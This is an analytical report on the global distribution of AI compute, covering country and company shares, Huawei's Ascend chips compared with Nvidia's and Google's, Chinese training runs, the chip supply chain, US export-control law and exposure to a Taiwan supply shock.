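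Counting planned capacity as existing compute can distort the ranking of countries, even if only one project is involved. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At the efficiency projected for 2030, it would have about 11 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 very large AI data centres on Epoch AI's list had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. This implies a world total of about 44 million, of which China's 10% would be 4.4 million. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would put the Emirates far ahead of China if it were counted as already built.

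Including plans also favours countries that announce them. The Federal Reserve's chart of planned clusters up to 2030 omits China because too little is known about Chinese projects, and its 2030 total includes some smaller projects with no completion date. The chart is a reasonable summary of known plans, but it can't be used to rank China against the Gulf.

Rankings by number of sites have a different problem, which is that they count large and small sites equally. China has three of the data centres on Epoch AI's list, about one in twenty, but a Chinese site and an American site can differ greatly in size, as Horinger and Colossus 2 show. The list also leaves out nearly three-quarters of the world's compute, which is in smaller or unidentified data centres.

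### What the rest of the world has and plans

If the world total is about 44 million H100-equivalents, the 18% outside the United States and China is roughly 8 million. No European country has a large share of the known clusters. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play only marginal roles. Governments and universities used to own many of the largest machines, but technology companies now build most of them, and the companies with the most money to spend are American.

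Some of the compute elsewhere is in countries with no frontier developer of their own. The DayOne campus in Johor, Malaysia, would alone account for about 7% of all compute outside the United States and China.

Johor is hard to classify because companies often operate outside their home countries, and this happens throughout the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine activities in the AI supply chain, only one of which takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the reverse, with four activities on its soil and one linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity is enough to establish government control. Malaysia could tax a data centre in Johor or cut off its power, but it could not easily replace the chips if Washington stopped their supply.

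The Gulf states have the largest plans relative to their size. The first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus is a 1-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE, and in 2025 the Saudi state-backed company Humain announced plans for about 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. The Gulf states need American permission to buy the chips, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. That many chips would draw roughly a tenth of a gigawatt, a small fraction of either plan. War is also a risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out.

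Cheap energy gives countries only a limited advantage in producing compute. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), models the trade in compute between 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%. Chips make up most of the cost, and every country pays roughly the world price for them. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can therefore cancel out the savings from cheap power. In the model, successful exporters need credible power contracts, enforceable data rules and political alignment with their customers. The Gulf states can finance their own data centres, but alignment with the United States is one condition of getting the chips.

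Europe has more modest plans. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip matched Google's TPUv7, which equals 2.3 H100s, all five together would have about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Colossus 2 already has. The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies compute under European law, which would be somewhat useful in a dispute with Washington. But they would barely change countries' shares of the world's compute, since at the recent rate of growth the world adds that much in about a week.

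### Five companies own most of it

Compute is much less concentrated among companies than among countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five would add at least 0.10 to a concentration index for companies, which is the amount if their shares were equal. The effective number of owners is therefore at most ten, and lower if one of the five has much more than the others. The effective number of countries is below two.

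If the world's compute grew about eightfold over those seven quarters, as the 3.3-fold annual rate implies, the five companies' compute grew about ninefold and other owners' compute about sixfold. The companies' high share is useful to a government because orders to five American firms would cover most of the world's AI chips, including many outside the United States.

However, the firms that own the chips use them for much more than frontier AI. They run AI features in search and other products, rent chips to cloud customers, and run models for OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller developers. The frontier laboratories use only part of the American total, and they divide that part among competing projects and between training models and running them. Any one laboratory can therefore use less than the 72% American share. A government that wanted all of it for a single project would have to take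 chips from paying customers.

A frontier training run also doesn't need a large share of the world's compute. The trillion-parameter example at the start used 100,000 H100s, which is 0.2% of the world total of 44 million. China's 10% could supply more than forty clusters of that size, if its chips were in the right places, with adequate memory and networks. The American advantage is more likely to affect how many experiments developers can run, how large their biggest models are and how many people can use them.

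### Findings that hold under every method

The United States ranks first in every estimate, including the one based on ordinary data-centre electricity. When only AI chips are counted, the US share is above 70% by both location and ownership, and the concentration index is above 0.5. The cluster dataset, the customs records and the ownership data have different gaps, so their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone. They aren't fully independent, though, because Epoch AI contributed to all three and they use its assumptions about how to compare chips.

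China's share is much less certain. The chip-based estimates range from just over 5% to 15%, which means the United States has between five and about fourteen times as much compute. But no plausible correction brings China close to the United States. If the customs estimate missed all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate, counting them would raise China's share from 10% to 15%. Also counting the compute that Chinese companies rented abroad would raise it to about 21%, still less than a third of the American share.

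The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. It consists mainly of the 78% reported for the first half of 2026, though the American advantage in data-centre spending has also doubled since 2023. The ranking of countries below China is even less certain, because a single large campus can move a small country several places.

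## What chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei show

Nvidia's largest competitors, Google, Amazon and AMD, are also American, so their chips are not evidence against a US monopoly on frontier AI, though people often cite them as such. When a developer switches from Nvidia to Google, the US government still has authority over the supplier. Only rival chips designed outside the United States count against a national monopoly, and most of those come from Huawei and other Chinese companies.

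In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Nvidia had about 66% of the total and Google about 22%. The concentration index by company is 0.48, roughly what it would be if two equal suppliers shared the market. By country, the United States has 97% and China 3%, which gives an index of 0.94. If AMD and Amazon took half of Nvidia's sales between them, the company index would fall to about 0.25, but the country index would stay at 0.94.

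Those figures leave out China's smaller chip companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China produces, so including the other Chinese companies would raise China's share to just under 4%. The shares are also based on who designs the chips, not who manufactures them.

### How TPUs and Trainium differ from GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics chips, but programmers can use them for almost any calculation that splits into many parallel parts. An H100 has 132 small processors, each with general-purpose arithmetic units and a special unit that multiplies blocks of numbers.

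Google's TPU does most of its arithmetic in a few large grids of simple units that multiply and add. Numbers enter at the edge of a grid, and each unit passes them to its neighbour, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. This saves energy and silicon, but it works well only for large, regular multiplications like those in AI models, and the software has to plan the movement of data in advance. Amazon's Trainium has the same basic design.

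The networks differ too. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs through switches so they can all send data at full speed at once. Google links up to 9,216 TPUv7 chips in blocks of 64, and data for a distant chip may have to pass through others. Epoch AI notes that Google's layout makes very large systems economical but makes their speed depend more on how programmers divide up the work.

Google and Amazon also save money by designing their own chips. Google designs the architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom, another American company, turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for it. Nvidia's B200 has about the same peak arithmetic and costs about $6,400 to make, but Nvidia sells it for roughly $30,000 to $40,000. That markup gives every large cloud company a reason to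 find another supplier, and the richest cloud companies are American.

### Frontier models on Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's Gemini models are the clearest evidence that a frontier developer can do without Nvidia. In its Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025), Google said it trained the models on groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips in several data centres.

Amazon built two very large data centres for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 they held about a million of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had disclosed. A Trainium2 can do about two-thirds as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so a million of them equal roughly 670,000 H100s. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company had delivered the TPUv7 "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", according to Constellation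 Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. A developer with this many chips can do serious work without Nvidia, but this evidence doesn't show which chips trained which Claude model.

OpenAI still relies mostly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but that may soon change. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

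AMD's record shows that a good chip is not enough to win customers. By Epoch AI's figures, its MI300X, released in 2023, could do a third more arithmetic per second than Nvidia's H100 and had more than twice the memory. Two years later AMD supplied only 5% of the compute shipped. CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is part of the reason, because developers have used and refined it for more than fifteen years. Google and Amazon can avoid relying on CUDA because they write much of their own software and are their own largest or second-largest customers.

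Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, and their total compute doubled because a larger share were recent models. Nvidia is expected to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, an average of 5.75 million a quarter, so TPUs now add about a third as much compute as Nvidia's chips do. Epoch AI also found that Google already owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

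Tan also told analysts that Google's next chip, the TPU 8i, matches or beats Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU. He was promoting his own product, and Google designed the chip for running models, so his comparison is weak evidence of how the two chips compare for training.

All these output figures are rough. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36% in January 2026, and in March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. But such errors shift estimated compute from one American company to another and barely affect the national totals. If Washington bars a foreign buyer from Nvidia's best chips, that buyer cannot expect to get equivalent ones from Google or AMD, because Washington can apply the same rule to them.

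### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's current generation of chips, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions, one for each stage of answering a prompt. The AI model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. The 950PR, in production since early 2026, has 128 gigabytes of slower memory and suits the first stage. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the same processor with faster memory and suits the second.

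The 950DT is the fairer chip to compare with Nvidia's main products. The B300 is the strongest chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The specifications below come from Epoch AI and its earlier work on Chinese hardware.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | late 2026 (planned) | 2022 | 2025 |
| Peak 8-bit operations a second | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
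| Memory | 96 or 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other chips, each way | 1.0 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $25,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's 950DT is much closer to Nvidia's B300 at moving data than at calculating. It calculates half as fast as an Nvidia chip from 2022 and a fifth as fast as the B300. With 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to run models, the B300 is almost seven times as fast. The B300's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is only twice the 950DT's, and their links to other chips are about equally fast on paper.

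Price narrows the gap further. At the prices in the table, the B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950PR, and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's real prices are uncertain, though. The company expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That is $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips it is likely to make this year. If a 950PR sells for about that much, the B300 gives only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

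How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's depends on whether they are training models or running them. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's, according to a leaked transcript. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested that ratio with an engineering model. For running AI models, a GB300, which is a B300 in Nvidia's full system, delivered about three times the performance of Huawei's 950DT, so Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for that purpose. For training, the GB300 delivered eight to ten times as much. Training needs more arithmetic, and every chip in the cluster must keep exchanging results, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

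Cunningham also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, which would remove a common objection to Chinese chips. But Epoch AI's projections for Huawei's Horinger data centre seem inconsistent with that estimate. Epoch AI expects a new building there to add 135 megawatts for about 76,000 950DTs, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including servers and networking. A B300 draws 1.2 kilowatts on its own and does roughly three times as much work. The 950DT's energy efficiency will remain uncertain until someone measures large installations of it.

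Software widens the gap on every kind of work. In one test, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as many tokens with one program for running models as with another. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, is about a decade younger. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

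Huawei is working on the problem. It has published much of CANN's code, and it made the 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for CUDA's way of organising work. Chinese developers have few alternatives, so they have a strong incentive to find and fix faults. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way, through years of use by demanding customers.

### How Huawei links weaker chips into one system

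Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's standard system has 72 GPUs in one rack. At 16-bit precision, the Huawei system has about 1.6 times the peak arithmetic speed of a rack of B300s, but uses more than five times as many chips. In both systems, every chip can send data to any other at its full connection speed, but that speed is less than half as high in Huawei's.

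Huawei planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of up to 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026. At full size, it can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 1,640 Nvidia B300s, or 23 Nvidia racks. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection at this size, so it builds the network in layers. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Two chips in the same rack communicate quickly, but data traveling between distant racks passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

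Nvidia's network also slows down when data leaves the 72-GPU rack, from 900 to 100 gigabytes a second per chip. Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack, and more of the work fits there because its GPUs are more powerful.

Large systems help most with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. If an operator spreads the experts over more chips, each chip has less to store and less to read from memory, so weak chips are less of a disadvantage. Huawei says 96% of the messages this produces are only two bytes long. If so, the bandwidth of each link matters less than how fast a chip can send and receive messages.

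Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well a SuperPoD performs when thousands of chips communicate at once. A system this large needs far more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-GPU racks.

### Which models Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips

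Many Chinese companies run finished models on domestic chips. Training models on them is harder and matters more for the monopoly argument, because a country that can only run models on its own chips still needs foreign hardware to train new ones.

Until recently, very few language models were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on domestic hardware was Spark 3.5, from the speech-recognition company iFlytek, in January 2024. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on its Ascend chips, using about 6,000 of them in one run.

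The best evidence now comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. This rules out the Ascend 910C and 950, and Cunningham concludes that Meituan probably used the older 910B or something similar. Meituan completed the run without having to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, which suggests that it can keep a very large domestic cluster working.

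The amount of computation was modest, however. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a twelfth of the total in the trillion-parameter example at the start. If the chips were 910Bs, 50,000 of them could, at peak, do about as much arithmetic per second as 19,000 H100s. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, but worse than the best American and Chinese models. Meituan has shown that a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, though not yet one at the frontier.

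It is less certain how much of the training for DeepSeek's V4 ran on Ascend chips. DeepSeek optimised the model for them, and Reuters reported that it had used them in some of the training. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, is by far the most demanding stage. In later stages, developers often have the model generate many answers and reward the better ones, which puts much the same load on the chips as serving users. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend chips could have handled much of that later work. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them for pre-training, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

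DeepSeek's plans follow the same division. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia to serve its users and has no current plans to train on them, according to Bloomberg's sources (cited in TechNode, 2026). The order would take half of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, is a useful benchmark for whether such a cluster could train a model near the frontier, because some Western commentators rank it with the frontier models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat its pre-training in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. But the final run may take a fifth or less of the total compute, because developers first have to test designs and train smaller versions. A Chinese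 company would therefore need 50,000 to 100,000 of the new chips for much of a year. That is within China's means, but only if one company can get that many chips at once and doesn't need them to serve customers.

Other Chinese chips would not help much with a single large training run. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller companies make their own. These chips use different software, networks and number formats, so a developer cannot easily combine them in one training cluster. But they can take over experiments and serving users, which frees the Ascend chips for training.

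### Why counting chips exaggerates Huawei's position

Nvidia no longer dominates the AI chip market in China. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 678,000 AI chips there, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28%. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports these figures from the market-research firm IDC. Alibaba had 7% and Cambricon 5%.

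In June, the research firm TrendForce forecast an even larger shift, with foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market falling from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). IDC counts chips over six months, while TrendForce forecasts the server market for a full year. Both could be right if Nvidia sells little in China in the second half. If it sold nothing more there and the market stayed the same size, its share for the year would be about 17%.

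Huawei's position looks much weaker in H100-equivalents. Its average chip in 2026 has about 59% of an H100's computing power, so the 572,000 chips it shipped in six months equal roughly 335,000 H100s. The 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter equal 2 million H100s. Huawei's six-month shipments were 72% of Google's three-month shipments by number of chips, but only 17% by compute.

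The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia inside China could be wrong in either direction because IDC's published figures don't separate Nvidia's chips by model. The weakened H20 can do about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, while the H200 can do as much as the H100. Huawei supplied more than three times as much compute in China as Nvidia did if all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, but half as much if they were all H200s.

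### How much compute Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would provide as much compute as about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or at most 6% given the uncertainty ranges. Jensen Huang's remark that Huawei ships millions of chips is close to Epoch's estimate of the number, but those chips would add less compute in a year than Google's TPUs added in one quarter.

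IDC's count provides a partial check on this estimate. To reach 1.5 million chips, Huawei would have to make about 930,000 in the second half of the year, considerably more than it shipped in China in the first, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Estimates of past output also vary widely. The US Commerce Department put 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of what most analysts estimated, perhaps because it counted only chips made in China without foreign parts.

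Huawei's reliance on foreign parts also explains the forecast that its output could be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. This forecast assumes that Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. On the same assumption, its output in 2026 is just 0.5% of Nvidia's, so its share would double by 2028. The 1% is not comparable with the 4% figure, which includes chips that Huawei makes with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and a large number with slower memory.

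The gap comes mostly from memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 chip performance should matter almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. Multiplying the two ratios gives an overall gap of nearly 200 to one. By 2028 Chinese factories should make much more memory, which would cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times. But Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's and will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the overall gap will still be about 100 to one.

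The 1% is best read as a pessimistic case for Huawei because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, whose slower memory Huawei can probably buy from Chinese factories. In 2026 the 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese memory together come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The 1% also excludes smuggling, but even an implausible amount, ten times China's own supply to Huawei, would raise Huawei's output in 2028 to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, Huawei's share using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

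McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also concludes that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He wrote it to argue for keeping export controls.

Huawei took almost three years to bring its Horinger site to 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building with AI chips opened in June 2025, and a third opened in August 2026. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would be 13% of what Colossus 2 has now. A second phase with up to 50 buildings, reported but unconfirmed, would narrow the gap, but Huawei would have to find the chips for it.

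A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, probably has more computing power from Chinese chips than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2, and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The estimate assumes that the site uses Ascend 910C chips. ByteDance may be the user, but that is only a guess. VNET, the company that runs the campus, says the site handles training work. If the estimate is right, the campus already has about six times as much domestic compute as Meituan used for LongCat.

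### Huawei's own claims and plans

In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the American restrictions on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The claim was premature. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The claim is becoming more accurate as Huawei moves production of the 950 to Chinese factories.

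Huawei would not close the gap with Nvidia even if it met every date on its roadmap. It plans to release a new Ascend chip each year, and expects the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 to each double the performance of its predecessor. The 970 would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, slightly less than the B200, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. It would have less than a quarter of the arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's Rubin, which is two years older, but about 65% of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

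After that, Huawei is counting on stacking one layer of processing circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would let it fit more transistors into the same area without the advanced machines it cannot buy. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that the first has 54% more transistors in the same area and uses 41% less power.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone-sized pieces work, only about 12% of pieces the size of a large AI processor will. A stack needs two working pieces, so if Huawei joined them without testing them first, about half of the phone-sized stacks would work, but only 1–2% of the large ones. Huawei can improve those odds with smaller pieces and better factories, and China has long experience in assembling and packaging chips.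 But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly expects to stack denser circuits in its chips in 2028.

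## Who makes the chips, and how well the United States can withhold them

Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it needs foreign suppliers as much as Huawei does. American companies designed about 97% of the AI compute shipped at the end of 2025, but foreign factories made nearly all of it. American law covers goods that foreign factories make with American machines and software. The US government can therefore still forbid the sale of most of these chips to a foreign buyer, but large numbers of chips have reached China anyway.

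### One chip from design to data centre

Companies in several countries help make a single chip such as Nvidia's B300. Engineers lay out its circuits with design software, most of which comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from a US-based division of Germany's Siemens. Nvidia sends the design to TSMC, which starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers. TSMC coats each wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. Japanese companies supply roughly 90% of photoresist. A lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer and add new material. TSMC repeats the cycle for dozens of layers, which takes about three months.

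ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, but it relies on other countries for parts of its machines. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, and ASML builds the light source at its own plant in San Diego. Chip factories also need etching, deposition and inspection machines, which come mainly from three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

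*Global Supply Chain Risk Assessment*, an unsigned briefing, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. It also cites TrendForce figures showing that TSMC received between 64% and 71% of contract chipmakers' revenue worldwide in the first three quarters of 2025. The 90% figure is more relevant to AI because the revenue share also covers simple chips for cars and appliances.

The finished processors still need high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix had about 62% of that market in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, according to Counterpoint Research. Micron is American but makes this memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC then mounts two processors and eight stacks of memory on a shared base, usually in Taiwan. The layer beneath that base contains an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Finally, manufacturers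 such as Foxconn build the chips into servers in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US) | 97% of compute shipped, late 2025 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Photoresist | several companies (Japan) | 90% |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
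| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | 79%, mid-2025 |
| Packaging of AI chips | mainly TSMC (Taiwan) | nearly all |

None of these inputs can stand in for another, so the scarcest one sets the output:

finished chips = min(processors, sets of memory, packaging capacity)

Suppose factories can make processors for 10 million chips and memory for 8 million, but can package only 7 million. Total output is then 7 million chips, and only more packaging capacity can raise it. A government that can halt any one of the three steps can reduce output to zero.

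### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave a country. American law also covers foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, usually 25%. But a processor made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, so Washington relies on the foreign direct product rule, which covers products based on how they were made.

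The rule covers an AI chip only if the factory that made it used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory does, because it needs machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. The chip must also be powerful enough to be on the control list. If both conditions are met, the destination and the buyer determine whether the seller needs an American licence. A Taiwanese company can therefore need Washington's permission to sell a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer.

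The United States used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended the approach to advanced AI chips in October 2022. The newest controls keep the AI-chip rule's worldwide scope, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A covered chip stays under American law wherever it goes, although shipping it to many destinations requires no licence.

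Foreign companies have good reason to obey the rule. A chipmaker that breaks it can lose American spare parts, software updates and service engineers, and without them its production lines would soon stop. This dependence is why the AI Futures Project places TSMC within the American sphere of influence. TSMC also earns most of its revenue from American customers and would risk losing them if it broke the rule.

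Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, however. If Washington cut off TSMC's equipment, Nvidia and TSMC's other customers would lose their supply of processors. The United States can therefore credibly threaten to use the rule against a single order for a Chinese customer, but much less credibly in a general dispute with Taiwan. The Netherlands also has its own law. China has never received an extreme ultraviolet machine because the Dutch government, partly under American pressure, has refused to license one.

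The rule can also fail when a manufacturer does not know who its real customer is. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020, yet processors made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910C. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) refers to a "secret pipeline" from TSMC to China. In response, American rules now require manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has American approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption.

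### What Arizona can replace

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan by getting TSMC to build plants in Arizona. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors from the Phoenix plant, but the processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A blockade of Taiwan at that time would have left the Phoenix plant with processors that nobody could finish in large numbers.

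*Geopolitics*, an online guide updated in June 2026, says TSMC expected its Arizona output to rise by 80% in 2026 and planned to make its 2-nanometre generation there by 2028. TSMC began making that generation in Taiwan in late 2025, so Arizona would be two to three years behind. These figures are weak evidence because the guide has no named author, and an 80% increase is hard to interpret without the starting quantity.

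TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once it completes the whole site. An industry forecast cited by Campanella and Haigh (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's capacity for chips below ten nanometres at almost 30% by 2032, if companies carry out their plans, and China's at only 2%. The Chinese figure already looks too low, given how many processors Goujon and colleagues think Chinese factories could make for Huawei in 2027.

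If the American forecast is right, losing Taiwan's chips in 2032 would damage American AI much less than losing them today. The plants in the United States would still need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese photoresist and mostly Korean memory. Foreign companies would also own most of these plants, although American police and courts would have authority over them, which they don't have over plants in Taiwan.

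### What a shock to Taiwan would do

China may lose more than the United States if the chip supply breaks down. In an October 2026 report by Daniel Carey, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The report models two cases, a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the economies, by tracing chips through input-output tables.

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry for each dollar of its own output. If the matrix A holds those purchases, the total requirement, including what suppliers buy from their own suppliers, is

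(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Here I is the output itself, A is the purchases from direct suppliers, A² is what those suppliers buy in turn, and so on. Suppose a phone maker buys $30 of chips and a $20 screen for each phone. If chips make up a quarter of the screen's cost, the phone depends on $35 of chips. The total across the economy includes the dependence of carmakers and machine builders that never deal with TSMC.

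The simplest version of this method assumes that companies keep using inputs in fixed proportions and ignores stockpiles and new suppliers, so it is most reliable for a sudden, short disruption. The tables usually group many products together, which can put a B300 in the same category as a chip in a washing machine. China assembles much of the world's electronics, so it would be heavily exposed even if it bought no advanced AI chips. A ratio of 2.7 describes relative exposure and does not mean that China's economy would shrink 2.7 times as much.

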